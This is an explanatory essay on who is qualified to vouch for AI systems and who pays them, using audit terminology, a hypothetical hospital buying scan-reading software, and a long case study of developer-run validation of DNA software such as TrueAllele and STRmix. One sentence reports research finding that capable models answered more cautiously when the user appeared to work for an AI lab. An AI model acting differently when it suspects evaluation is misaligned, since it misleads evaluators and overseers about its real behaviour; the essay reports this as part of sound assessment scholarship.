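# Who is qualified to vouch for an AI system, and who pays them

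## What it means to vouch for an AI system

Vouching for an AI system means telling other people that it is safe, accurate or lawful, knowing that they will probably act on the statement without repeating the work behind it. The statement "this model is safe to release" could come from a safety team employed by the developer (the company that built the model), an outside testing firm under contract with the developer, a government institute, a university group funded by charitable grants, or an expert witness hired by one side of a lawsuit. The reasons for believing the statement differ a good deal among these sources, but a buyer, regulator, judge or board member who has only the statement cannot tell which of them made it.

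Demand for outside opinions on AI systems is growing. Six large AI companies have agreed under a voluntary White House accord to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* lists many other moves in the same direction, including recent state laws. But the word "auditor" leaves most practical matters open, including what kind of work the auditor will do.

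### The kinds of assessment

Suppose a hospital is thinking of buying software that reads chest scans and flags possible lung cancers. The developer is also the vendor here, since it is selling the software to the hospital. An assessor is any person or body that evaluates, audits or certifies such a system and reports on it to others.

The vendor will probably offer the hospital a validation study, which tests a method on cases with known answers to measure how often and in what conditions it is right. The vendor might have run the software on 2,000 old scans from patients whose later biopsies or follow-up confirmed whether they had cancer, then counted the tumours it caught and the false alarms it raised. An evaluation is any technical test of what a system does, with or without known answers. For example, an engineer could feed the software blurred scans, or scans from an unfamiliar machine,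 and see how its output changes. An audit checks a company's systems, controls or claims against stated criteria. An auditor might examine whether the vendor kept the 2,000 test scans out of the software's training data, or whether it fixes reported faults within the time its policy allows.

Vouching for an AI system means stating that it meets a requirement. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, calls this attestation and separates it from testing, which produces information. If a laboratory reports that an AI system caught 91 percent of cancers, somebody still has to decide whether 91 percent is enough and sign their name to that decision.

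Certification is a formal statement by an assessor that a product, organisation or person meets a standard. It applies only to what was assessed, so a genuine certificate for a vendor's management procedures may contain nothing about how many tumours its scan-reading software misses. Accreditation is a formal finding by a higher body that an assessor is competent and impartial enough to do its work. For example, a national accreditation body might accredit the laboratory that certifies the scan-reading software.

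People in the field use the terms for vouching inconsistently. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study based on interviews with 15 professionals and experts, uses "certification" for the competence of individual professionals and "accreditation" for organisations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) extends "evaluation" to measuring whole companies as well as models. The confusion is worst with the labels for how close an assessor is to what it assesses.

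The standard terms come from *Conformity assessment* (2020), published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. An assessment is first-party if the provider of the product does it, second-party if someone with a user's interest in the product does it, and third-party if the body doing it is independent of the provider and has no user interest. The label does not depend on who signed a contract with whom, and an outside consultant who works on the provider's behalf and under its control still counts as first-party. Groves and colleagues instead call an assessor second-party if it has a contract with the assessed company, and third-party only if it has none. If the provider of the scan software hires an independent firm with no user interest to test it, that firm is third-party under the ISO/IEC definition and second-party under theirs.

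| Who tests the software | ISO/IEC | Groves and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's own engineers | First-party | First-party |
| A consultant whom the vendor hires and directs | First-party | Second-party |
| A laboratory that the vendor pays but does not control | Third-party | Second-party |
| The hospital's own physicists, before any purchase | Second-party | Third-party, on a literal reading |
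| A university group with no tie to either side | Third-party | Third-party |

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses a looser definition, requiring only that the assessors be external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, this would include colleagues from another department. The most useful definition of third-party assessment is close to the international standard. It is assessment by a body that neither made the system nor is buying it, regardless of who pays for the assessment. Under this definition, who paid still has to be found out separately. The label "third-party" on a report is also weak evidence of independence, because a laboratory that depends on the vendor's fees can use it correctly.

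### Competence and independence

A reader needs to know whether an assessor is competent to find what is wrong with an AI system and free to report it.

Accounting researchers put the two together long ago. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, cite a 1981 definition by DeAngelo, for whom audit quality is the joint probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Written out, that is

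P(discover and report) = P(discover) × P(report, given discovery).

Suppose the scan software misses tumours in patients with scarred lungs. One laboratory has a 90 percent chance of noticing this but, with its next contract in mind, only a 30 percent chance of telling the hospital. The hospital then learns of the fault 27 percent of the time. A less skilled laboratory with a 50 percent chance of noticing and a 90 percent chance of telling would do better, at 45 percent. The numbers are invented, but the multiplication is the point: a very low figure on either side ruins the product, however good the other one is. (The definition leaves out the opposite error, the assessor who reports faults that are not there. A competence check has to cover that as well.)

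Freedom to report has two parts, which are separate in the international standard. Independence is freedom from another organisation's control or authority, and impartiality is objectivity about the outcome. A laboratory can be fully independent of the vendor and still hope for repeat business. That hope is a conflict of interest, a tie that gives an assessor a reason to reach or avoid a particular finding.

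Competence and independence are hard to combine because the people who know a system best are often the people who built it. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, says that self-assessment offers better access to the relevant material but warns that companies may judge themselves more leniently than an outsider would. Bogen (2025), in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, sorted hundreds of assessment methods by scope and independence and found the same trade-off between access and credibility throughout.

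Outside evaluators can gain some of the knowledge they lack by working more closely with an AI company, but this may make them less independent. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that auditors need access to people more than to documents. But he also expected that auditors with a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks would find it hard to criticise their new friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle, called Amodei's plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

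The developer also controls the non-public information that an assessor needs to be competent. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually share this information with outsiders through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. A developer can also decline to give an assessor access next time.

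Outsiders can know more than insiders. The hospital's radiologists know their own patients and scanners better than any vendor does. Brundage and colleagues also point to pre-release testing by the British and American government AI institutes, which found safety problems that developers then fixed. Being an insider can also distort a test. Krywko describes work by researchers at the nonprofit lab Transluce, who kept the tasks the same and changed only who the user appeared to be. The most capable models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI lab, though the effects were small on average.

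One way to ease the conflict is to divide the labour. In *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Buck separates generating facts from analysing evidence, and expects outsiders to generate only a small share of the facts that matter. The vendor would run the scans and the outsider would judge what the results mean. Most assessment will probably have to work this way, because the vendor has the access. But the outsider then has to know that the vendor handed over everything relevant. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem and regard it as the core difficulty of the most demanding audits.

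### Who might pay, and for what

The developer, the buyer, a government, an insurer, a philanthropic funder, or a party to a lawsuit could plausibly pay someone to vouch for an AI system. Each would use the result for its own purpose, which affects the findings it wants.

The developer wants to release and sell its system, preferably on schedule, but it also has honest reasons to want a hard test. Brundage and colleagues mention catching faults before they become expensive incidents, winning over hesitant customers, and having evidence to show a court. (Many of the paper's authors work for bodies that assess or insure AI, including the evaluator METR and the AI Underwriting Company, so its claims about the benefits of audits should be read with a little caution.) A developer may therefore be quite willing to pay for an assessment that finds problems if the results stay private, but much less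 willing if its customers will read them. Both preferences can affect the same assessment under developer-pays, the arrangement in which the company being assessed chooses the assessor and pays the fee. The developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), wants outside assessments to build confidence in safety claims and supplement expertise "where appropriate", but holds that they cannot replace internal processes.

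As the buyer, the hospital wants to know how well the software will work on its own patients, and before it signs, it has no reason to favor the vendor. But it may also want a document showing that it took reasonable care in case a patient sues, and for that purpose a certificate that reports no problems is more useful than a rigorous test that might find some. Testing is also expensive if fifty hospitals each pay to repeat the same work on the same product, and a small hospital may have no one able to do it.

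An insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk, so it has about as strong a reason as any payer to want an accurate test. But that reason applies only to harms the policy covers. If the policy excludes harm from AI, as some now do, the insurer has little reason to pay for a test.

Governments pay to protect the public and enforce the law, but a government can also want its AI industry to grow. Groves and colleagues note that Britain's prime minister has pressed regulators to commit to a "growth agenda". Philanthropic funders have nothing to sell, but a foundation that exists to reduce some danger may find evidence of that danger more interesting than evidence of its absence. Litigants are the simplest case, because everyone in the courtroom knows which side is paying each expert. A patient whose cancer the software missed pays one expert to find fault with it, and the vendor pays another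 to defend it.

### Misleading without a false sentence

None of these interests has to lead to a lie. Fraud means knowingly stating something false, such as reporting results for scans that nobody ran. Bias is a tendency to favour one answer, and it can shape a report in which every sentence is true.

A vendor can bias an evaluation before it starts. If the vendor interviews five laboratories and hires the one with the least demanding methods, it will get the report it wanted even if that laboratory does its honest best.

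The scope of an assessment also limits what a buyer can learn from it. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a buyer who wants to know that a coffee pot is electrically safe but learns too little from a standard that covers the cord but not the heating element. The scan software might pass a scrupulous test on adults with healthy lungs and a new scanner, which would not show how it performs on other patients or older scanners. A legal duty to audit does not fix this by itself. The Center for Democracy and Technology judges that New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools was apparently too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much.

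Unpublished failures are harder to spot. Suppose the software catches 85 percent of cancers and the vendor tests it on 100 patients who have the disease. By luck alone, about one such study in ten will show 90 percent or better. A vendor that runs five separate studies has roughly a 40 percent chance of getting at least one result that good. If it publishes only that study, the hospital will overestimate how many cancers the software catches, even though the study was real and accurately reported.

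Sometimes security or trade secrecy prevents the facts from being made public. Buck calls it "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an insult, when an assessor sees private facts and passes on only a conclusion. The hospital can then check only the assessor. Where disclosure is possible, NTIA calls it critical that auditors publish their scope and methods, so that readers can compare audits. A ban on false statements would catch none of the cases above, so it matters a great deal who chooses the assessor, sets the scope, and decides what to publish.

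### Two older fields, and the order of work

Courts and police faced these problems well before AI developers did. Forensic examiners study physical traces, such as fingerprints, bullets and DNA, to help establish what happened in a case. Reformers have pressed these examiners, many of whom work for police laboratories, to measure their error rates on samples with known answers.

Expert evidence is a specialist's opinion on matters beyond the ordinary knowledge of a judge or jury. In American courts, each side usually picks and pays its own specialist. Under the Daubert standard, US federal judges may admit expert evidence only if it is reliable. The standard is named after a 1993 Supreme Court case and is now part of Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence.

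The hospital, or anyone in its position, should start with the validation study, because a weak study can end the inquiry whoever ran it. It should then examine the assessor's competence, followed by the assessor's ties to the developer. A buyer or regulator who can still shape the arrangement should first settle who selects and pays the assessor, then agree on access, scope and the right to publish, and then check the arrangement against any legal requirements for independence. Somebody also has to supervise the assessors. If a dispute reaches court, the task is to question the developer's expert and weigh that expert against a rival. Judging which rules on credentials and independence have evidence behind them is possible only after all of this.

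## Reading validation studies that the developer ran

The best documented case of developers testing their own systems comes from crime laboratories. Two competing programs, TrueAllele and STRmix, interpret DNA that several people have left on the same object. The developers wrote or co-wrote many of the studies of how well the programs work, and scientists, government reviewers and judges have argued for a decade about how much those studies prove. Both programs are statistical models, whereas most current AI products are neural networks, but the argument applies to both because the buyer has to judge a test run by people with a strong interest in the result.

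TrueAllele belongs to Cybergenetics, a private company in Pittsburgh that Mark Perlin founded. By 2021 the software had featured in more than 850 criminal cases, according to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021). John Buckleton and Jo-Anne Bright of New Zealand's Institute of Environmental Science and Research (ESR) developed STRmix with Duncan Taylor of Forensic Science South Australia.

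### What the software calculates

A laboratory reads a DNA sample at about 20 standard places on the chromosomes, each called a locus. A person usually has two versions of the DNA at a locus, called alleles, one from each parent. An instrument shows each allele as a peak on a chart. If four people have handled a gun, up to eight alleles may overlap at a single locus. The process that copies the DNA also adds false peaks, and the DNA of someone who left only a few cells may produce no peak at all.

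Analysts used to handle this with judgement and simplified statistics, sometimes with very bad results. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), describes how Texas laboratories recalculated some old cases. In one, a reported chance of 1 in 1.4 billion became 1 in 36.

Probabilistic genotyping software replaces much of that judgement with an explicit model. It goes through the combinations of genotypes (each person's pair of alleles) that could lie behind the peaks, and weights each combination by how well it would explain them. It then reports a likelihood ratio, which Gill, Benschop and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems*, write as

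LR = Pr(O | H1) / Pr(O | H2).

Here O is the DNA profile that the laboratory observed, H1 is the hypothesis that the suspect contributed to it, and H2 is the hypothesis that an unknown person did instead. A ratio above 1 supports H1 and a ratio below 1 supports H2.

In an invented example with one locus, the peaks suggest that the unknown contributor has genotype A, with a weight of 0.8, or genotype B, with 0.2. One person in twenty has A, one in ten has B, and the suspect has A. The top of the fraction, which covers the case where the suspect contributed, is 0.8. The bottom, which covers the case where a stranger did, is each weight multiplied by the share of people with that genotype, then added together: (0.8 × 0.05) + (0.2 × 0.10) = 0.06. The ratio is 0.8 / 0.06, or about 13.

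The software treats the loci as independent and multiplies their ratios, so ten loci like this one would give a combined ratio of about 180 billion. Ratios in the billions or trillions come from multiplying modest numbers, and nobody has observed anything that rare directly. Errors multiply too, so if a wrong assumption doubled the ratio at each of the ten loci, the combined ratio would be about a thousand times too high.

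Readers can also easily mistake the likelihood ratio for the odds that the suspect contributed, which depend on the other evidence as well. If the other evidence puts those odds at 1 to 10,000, a likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises them only to 1 to 10.

### PCAST's demand for outside studies

PCAST called the new programs a major improvement on human judgement, but noted that their developers had carried out most of the studies evaluating them. It did not object to developers testing their own methods, but held that scientific validity also required studies by groups "not associated with the software developers". Those groups should vary the number of contributors, the share of DNA each one left, the total amount of DNA and the number of alleles the contributors shared. They should also find out when and why the programs disagreed. PCAST knew of no independent group that had compared the programs.

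The council concluded that the published evidence supported some programs on mixtures of three people, provided that the minor contributor (the person who left the least DNA) supplied at least 20 percent of the intact DNA and that there was enough DNA overall for the method to work. There was very little evidence beyond that range. For mixtures of four people, PCAST found two TrueAllele studies, which used 7 and 17 distinct mixtures, and two STRmix studies, which used 2 and 3. A validation of an important diagnostic test in medical genetics would typically use hundreds of samples, and a laboratory could prepare hundreds of DNA mixtures within a few weeks.

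In an addendum to its report, PCAST (2017) describes a meeting it called with both developers. Buckleton agreed that tests on different kinds of mixture were necessary, but Perlin contended that they weren't, because his software's approach made it mathematically impossible to implicate the wrong person. The council was not persuaded, since the mathematics of likelihood ratios is sound but any program that applies it has to make assumptions about how DNA behaves, and those can be wrong. Cybergenetics also objected in writing that PCAST was imposing arbitrary limits on a validated product, and that the defence could test the system for free.

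A proof about a model applies to the real system only as far as the model's assumptions hold, so somebody has to test those assumptions. This is also true of Perlin's argument, which would appeal to any developer who is confident in a design.

### What a clean test can prove

Two short calculations show how much a good test result is worth. They apply to any system that gives right and wrong answers.

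Suppose a program goes through 300 independent tests without an error. Its true error rate might still be above zero, because a program that fails rarely can get through 300 tests by luck. If the true rate is p, the chance of no errors in n tests is (1 − p)^n. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

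(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. With 300 tests, the limit is about 1 percent. A program that fails in 1 percent of cases would pass all 300 tests about one time in twenty, because 0.99 to the power of 300 is 0.049.

The approximation is rough for small samples, but the exact formula is just as easy to use. PCAST found at most seventeen four-person mixtures for either program. If a program made no errors on seventeen mixtures, its true error rate could still be about 16 percent.

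The other calculation concerns likelihood ratios. Suppose that the person whose DNA the laboratory compares with the mixture did not contribute to it, and that the model is right. To find the average ratio that such a person would get, multiply the ratio for each possible profile by that profile's probability under H2, and add up the results. The H2 terms cancel and leave the probabilities under H1, which add up to 1. So the average is 1. If more than one non-contributor in x got a ratio of x or higher, those people alone would push the average above 1. Therefore

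Pr(LR ≥ x | H2) ≤ 1/x.

A non-contributor should get a ratio of a thousand or more at most once in a thousand comparisons, and a ratio of a billion or more at most once in a billion. Testers can use this to catch a bad model. If ten in every thousand non-contributors got ratios above 1,000, something would be wrong with the software.

However, the rule cannot confirm the very large ratios that impress juries. A developer might compare a thousand non-contributors with mixtures and find that none gets a ratio of a billion. Correct software would produce that result, but so, almost certainly, would software so badly wrong that it gave such ratios to one innocent person in a million. By the 3/n rule, a thousand clean tests show only that the error rate is below 0.3 percent, which is three million times higher than one in a billion. Direct confirmation would take about three billion clean tests.

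Gill and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point to a partial remedy called importance testing. Roughly, the tester generates many simulated non-contributors who closely resemble the mixture, then corrects for the oversampling. This allows much larger ratios to be tested, but the correction relies on a model of how common each allele is.

### The STRmix developers' reply

*Internal validation of STRmix™* (Bright, Richards and colleagues, 2018) was the most substantial response to PCAST. It covered 2,825 mixtures of three to six people from 31 laboratories. The laboratories had already made the mixtures for their own checks, so the true contributors were known. The study went well beyond PCAST's limits. At least one person had contributed less than 20 percent of the DNA in about 70 percent of the apparent three-person mixtures, 97 percent of the four-person ones and all of the five-person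 ones.

ESR staff, who worked for the developer, used the software to compare each mixture with its true contributors and with 10,000 simulated people who had not contributed. In about 20 million comparisons with non-contributors, the highest ratio was 505,924, and only 20 ratios were above 10,000, compared with the roughly 2,000 that the 1/x rule would have allowed. STRmix therefore very rarely gave strong support for the wrong person on these mixtures, which is good evidence in its favour even though the developer produced it.

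The developers took some care to limit their influence on the study. They did not create or choose the mixtures, and they state that they removed nothing from the results. The laboratories estimated the number of contributors blind, as they would in a real case. The paper also lists each of the 20 worst false results, which AI developers could usefully do too.

But the 98 apparent five-person mixtures came from only 14 distinct combinations of people, because many laboratories had mixed DNA from the same few people, often their own staff, in different proportions. If the software had a fault that depended on whose DNA was in the mixture, the true sample size would be nearer to 14. Even a perfect result would then be consistent with an error rate of about 19 percent, compared with 3 percent for 98 independent tests.

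Bright and colleagues also corrected human errors before calculating the final results, for example where a laboratory had supplied the wrong reference profile. That is reasonable in a test of software, but human errors can also affect the evidence against a defendant. Of the 31 laboratories, 28 were already using STRmix in criminal cases. They were independent of the developer, ESR, in that it did not employ them, but a finding that the program was unreliable would have been very awkward for them.

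Other STRmix studies have similarly mixed authorship. *Internal validation of STRmix™*, by Moretti, Just and colleagues, reports the FBI laboratory's tests on 277 mixtures of DNA from two to five people. Buckleton, Bright and Taylor were three of its eight authors. Buckleton then said in a press release, *FBI Validates STRmix™ for use on up to Five-Person Mixtures*, that the study largely met PCAST's requirements. It may well have met those on the range of mixtures, but it did not meet the requirement for studies by groups unconnected with the developers.

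### The list of TrueAllele studies

Cybergenetics has answered its critics mainly by pointing to the number of its studies. Its *TrueAllele® Casework System* (2023) lists 43, with authors and, for most, employers. Perlin or his company is listed as an author on 28. The other 15 come mostly from police and other public laboratories, and include two master's theses and a 2011 study by two NIST scientists. Murphy's *Give Me Liberty or Give Me the Source Code* (2024), a guide for defence lawyers, therefore exaggerates in saying that TrueAllele has never had validation testing independent of its developers.

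The peer-reviewed evidence is less independent than the full list. Cybergenetics counts eight peer-reviewed validation studies, and Perlin is an author of seven. The eighth is a 2015 paper by Greenspoon, Schiermeier-Wood and Jenkins. Greenspoon and Schiermeier-Wood had published a TrueAllele study with Perlin the year before, though this does not make the 2015 paper wrong. There is less evidence from people with no connection to Perlin than a reader might assume from the count of 43.

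The 2014 paper that Perlin wrote with Greenspoon and Schiermeier-Wood covered 72 real criminal cases from Virginia. As Gill and colleagues observe, nobody knows the true answer in real casework. A study of real cases can measure how often the software links evidence to unrelated people, but it cannot establish who touched the evidence.

### Comparisons between programs

The remaining item on PCAST's list was how far the programs agree. Comparing programs can expose a problem even when the true answer is unknown, because two programs that give very different ratios for the same sample cannot both be right. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, since programs that share an assumption can make the same error.

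Gill and colleagues, who include developers of STRmix, EuroForMix and DNAStatistX, summarise several comparisons. Alladio and colleagues ran five programs and found that those using peak heights gave similar results, though one program's ratio might be roughly 1,000 or 10,000 times another's. That difference hardly matters if both ratios are in the trillions, but Hari Iyer, a NIST statistician, has warned that it could be crucial in some cases.

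People using the same program can also get different answers, which an error rate for the software alone would leave out. In one exercise with STRmix, analysts sent in 173 responses about a single sample. Nine wrongly excluded a true contributor because the analyst had assumed one person too few. The likelihood ratios in the other responses ran from about 20,000 to 4 million, mostly because of the settings laboratories had chosen for an earlier step.

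In a murder case in upstate New York, the two main programs disagreed on whether the evidence contained a trace of the defendant's DNA, about 1 percent of the sample, and nobody knows which was right. STRmix gave a ratio of about 100,000 in favour of the DNA being present. TrueAllele's figure is not public, but Gill and colleagues think it was plausibly just below 1, which would slightly favour the defendant. PCAST reports that the judge excluded the STRmix evidence because of insufficient validity testing. The defendant was later acquitted.

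NIST has made the broadest attempt to review the evidence from outside. When it released a draft in 2021, it announced that there was not enough publicly available data to assess independently how reliable the methods were. It then received 63 sets of comments, almost 450 pages in total, and considered newer studies before publishing the final version, written by NIST staff and a retired director of Forensic Science Ireland. *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) lists 20 published comparisons of programs. The final version omits the draft's concern about the lack of accepted criteria for difficult mixtures, but still concludes that there is too little public data for an external and independent assessment.

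STRmix's supporters responded with more testing. Kalafut (2022), who co-authored the 31-laboratory study while at the US Army's crime laboratory, presented a project in which eight laboratories analysed 115 mixtures and calculated over 61 million likelihood ratios. He described it as a direct response to NIST. But the sample is still 115 mixtures, however many ratios are calculated from it. More calculations would also not resolve NIST's complaint unless other scientists could get the data.

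The weaknesses in these studies are few distinct samples, a limited range of conditions, authors with ties to the product, and data that outsiders cannot easily obtain. The record contains no sign that either developer invented or falsified results. A buyer of AI software is probably much more likely to encounter these weaknesses than fraud.

### The fight over source code

Defence lawyers have often asked for the program's source code, the instructions its programmers wrote, which is more direct evidence than another validation study. TrueAllele's code is a trade secret. According to The Markup, neither the crime laboratories that use the program nor Cybergenetics's own employees get it. Perlin reported in 2019 that he had shown it to only one other person, according to a New York court decision that Murphy cites.

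Testing a program and reading its code can reveal different faults. Gill and colleagues distinguish between checking that the formulas are correct, checking that the code implements them, and checking the output on samples with known answers. A coding error that matters only when five people share a rare allele could go undetected in thousands of tests on simpler mixtures, and an engineer reading the code might spot it. But code can implement a bad model without error, and only testing would reveal that. Some defence experts want independent software verification, in which engineers from outside the development team check the program against a published standard.

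American appeals courts have mostly sided with the developers. In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), the federal Sixth Circuit reversed a trial judge and admitted STRmix evidence. It reasoned that scientists could test the program by making DNA mixtures in a laboratory and counting false inclusions and exclusions, and that publication in a peer-reviewed journal typically satisfies the peer-review part of the Daubert standard. New York's highest court accepted TrueAllele in *People v. Wakefield* (2022) without requiring the company to give the defence its source code. New York judges apply an older test, under which the relevant scientists must generally accept a method.

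The fullest recent ruling is *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (Bove, 2026). Pennsylvania police found a gun in a bag with Anderson's ID, and the state laboratory could not interpret the DNA on the gun. Cybergenetics treated the sample as a mixture of four people and reported a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion for Anderson. The Third Circuit upheld the admission of this evidence in March 2026. Judge Bove reasoned that Daubert requires a method the other side can test, and that Anderson's lawyers could have tested this one.

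The government had offered the defence a computer running TrueAllele, along with the DNA profiles from the case and about 27,000 other profiles from a university laboratory. The defence also had the program's algorithm, materials from its testing and a log of changes to the code. One of its experts had examined the source code in an earlier case, under a court order protecting the code's secrecy, although he had wanted more access than he got. At the hearing he identified no specific fault from that review. The defence relied on an industry average of six errors per thousand lines of code, which Bove dismissed as speculation.

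Perlin makes the same point forcefully in a column for Forensic Magazine, *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable* (2026). He asks why anyone would spend years reading code when they could run the program on data. The developers deserve credit here. A critic who has free access to a program but never tests it is in a weak position to call it untested, and Perlin has testified that more than 250 criminal defence teams have used TrueAllele.

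Still, the chance to run a test is much less useful to a buyer than a completed test. Defence lawyers have little time or money for research, and they need to win one case rather than map a program's limits. Even if Anderson's experts had run 27,000 tests without finding an error, the 3/n rule would have shown only that the error rate was below about 1 in 9,000. The government's expert gave an error rate of about 1 in 146 trillion for the result in this case. Confirming that figure directly would take more than 400 trillion tests without an error, so it must rest on the model.

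Some of the court's other reasoning would also be a poor guide for a buyer. Bove held that Perlin's authorship of seven of the eight peer-reviewed studies mattered little, because anonymous independent scientists had reviewed them. But peer reviewers usually read a paper without repeating the experiment. Bove also relied on Cybergenetics' runs of five other programs on the Anderson data, which gave ratios "similar" to TrueAllele's. All five pointed towards Anderson, and the two that Perlin calls the most powerful gave ratios in the trillions. But the five ratios in Perlin's own column range from 1.71 thousand to 17.2 trillion, so the highest was about ten billion times the lowest.

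Some courts have disagreed. Murphy reports that trial judges in Maryland and Louisiana have excluded TrueAllele results. In *United States v. Russell* (2024), the Ninth Circuit relied largely on NIST's draft when it faulted a trial judge for admitting STRmix evidence without a hearing. In a 2025 case where six biological relatives had used the same comforter, a federal judge in New York excluded DNA evidence because of gaps in the laboratory's capability. That ruling is on appeal, according to *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston*, a page from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL).

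Cybergenetics' *Appellate Decisions* (2026) counts more than fifty rulings admitting TrueAllele and nine appeals, all of which the company's side won. These rulings show that the program meets the legal threshold for admission, which Bove himself describes as lower than correctness. The judges were deciding whether a jury could hear the evidence, which the other side could then challenge. A hospital that buys scan software has no opposing lawyer to cross-examine the vendor, so it should ask for more than a court does.

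It should probably also spend less effort on source code. The behaviour of a modern AI model depends mostly on numbers it learned in training, and reading the code around them would reveal little about which tumours the model misses. Outside testing matters even more for such systems than for DNA software.

### A checklist for a developer's study

The hospital can ask six questions about any validation study that a vendor offers. If it cannot answer the questions about conditions and version from the study, it should wait until the vendor answers them, because the results may concern different patients or a different product. If the vendor wrote the study, the hospital should not reject it for that reason, but should insist on a good answer to the last question.

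1. Authorship. Who designed the test, ran the software and wrote the paper, and who employed each of them? The hospital should also check whether outside authors have published with the vendor before, or already use the product. An outside co-author who only supplied the scans has not checked the analysis.

2. Test set. Who chose the cases, and how did they establish the right answers? PCAST wanted researchers to fix their plan of analysis in advance and to hide the answers from the people under test. For AI, the vendor also has to show that the test cases were not in the training data. The hospital should then count distinct patients, since several scans of one person are not independent tests. If the software missed no cancers in 300 patients, its miss rate is probably below 1 percent. If the 300 scans came from 30 patients, the limit is closer to 10 percent.

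3. Conditions covered. A useful study states the range in which its results hold, as PCAST did with three people and 20 percent. For scan software, the range would include the make of scanner, the size of the tumours, and the patients' ages and other lung diseases. The hospital should compare this with its own records and treat anything outside the range as untested. An overall accuracy figure can hide a group that the software handles badly, so the results should be broken down by condition.

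4. Failures reported. How many cases did the researchers drop, correct or run again, and why? The vendor should describe the worst errors one by one and disclose every study it ran on the product, including those it did not publish. If a study reports no failures at all, the 3/n rule gives the error rate that it cannot exclude. The hospital should also find out whether the figures include mistakes by the people who will operate the software.

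5. Version tested. The study should give the exact version and settings, and the vendor should list every change since. The American standard for DNA software, which Cybergenetics reproduces, requires a laboratory to consider whether each change that could affect results calls for a new validation or a smaller check. If it does neither, it has to record its reasons. AI vendors can update a product that runs on their own servers without the customer noticing, so the hospital needs a promise of notice in the contract.

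6. Repeatability by others. Could a competent stranger get the test data and the software, run the study again and publish the result? The vendor should be able to name somebody who has done so, because an offer of access that nobody has taken up is not evidence of accuracy. If there is no such person, the hospital can run the software on a few hundred of its own old scans, with diagnoses that it has already confirmed, before it signs anything.

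## Checking that the assessor is competent

If nobody at a hospital can test the scan software, the hospital will have to hire somebody who can. Suppose a small testing firm sends it a proposal that lists the lead engineer's fifteen years of work on medical software, two colleagues' certificates in AI auditing, and a large hospital group that has used the firm before. The proposal contains nothing about how often the firm finds a fault when there is one.

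Experience improves people's judgement mainly when they learn afterwards whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but an assessor who approves a faulty product may hear about it years later or never. Reputation suffers from the same lack of feedback, because most clients cannot tell a thorough assessment from a superficial one that reached the same conclusion. A credential shows that someone once met a set of requirements, so its value depends on how good those requirements are. Measuring performance means giving the assessor cases with known answers and counting the mistakes. This takes much more work than reading a CV, but the history of forensic science suggests that it is worthwhile.

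### The FBI's hair examiners

For decades, examiners at the FBI's laboratory compared hairs from crime scenes with hairs from suspects under a microscope and told juries their conclusions. They had long experience and worked for probably the best-known crime laboratory in the world. The FBI later reviewed their testimony with the Justice Department, defence lawyers and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people.

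By April 2015 the reviewers had checked 268 trials in which an examiner's testimony helped the prosecution. Examiners had made erroneous statements in 257 of them, or 96 percent, according to the Innocence Project's *FBI Agents Gave Erroneous Testimony*. At least 35 of the defendants had received death sentences, and the reviewers found errors in 33 of those cases. Of the 28 examiners, 26 had made such errors in testimony or laboratory reports, according to NACDL's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015).

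Wisconsin Watch's *Hair analysis* (2017) describes the errors hair examiners made. Some stated or implied that a hair could have come from only one person, which nobody can establish with a microscope. Some attached a statistical weight to the comparison. Examiners also wrongly cited the number of hairs they had compared over their careers as if it measured their accuracy.

The 96 percent measures how often the reviewers found overstatements, not how often hair comparison picks the wrong person. When 26 of 28 people overstate their evidence, the cause is more likely to be shared training and habits than individual carelessness, and another ten years in the same laboratory would not have corrected that.

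### What the 2009 report found about certificates

*Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, which the National Academies' National Research Council published in 2009, was the broadest review of qualifications in forensic science. Witnesses told its committee that "nearly anyone with a garage and some capital" could in theory open a forensic laboratory. Only New York, Oklahoma and Texas required laboratories to be accredited, and certification of individual examiners was voluntary.

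The committee thought that certification should be compulsory, as it typically is for nurses and engineers. It also wanted examiners to learn scientific principles through formal education. But it noted that some certifying bodies seemed to lack stringent requirements, and it quoted the medical examiners' association as saying that a certificate usually means the holder has reached at least the minimum level of competence. Knowing that an assessor meets a minimum is useful to a buyer who would otherwise have no information, but it does not help much in choosing between two certified assessors.

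The report also distinguished between open and blind proficiency tests, in which a tester gives an examiner cases whose answers only the tester knows. The examiner knows that an open test is a test, while a blind test is disguised as an ordinary case. A 2002 survey found that 274 of 351 public laboratories did some proficiency testing. Almost all of these used open tests, and only 26 percent used blind ones. Cost was one obstacle to blind testing. A Justice Department panel had estimated that a blind DNA testing scheme would cost $500,000 to $1 million a year for one test per laboratory.

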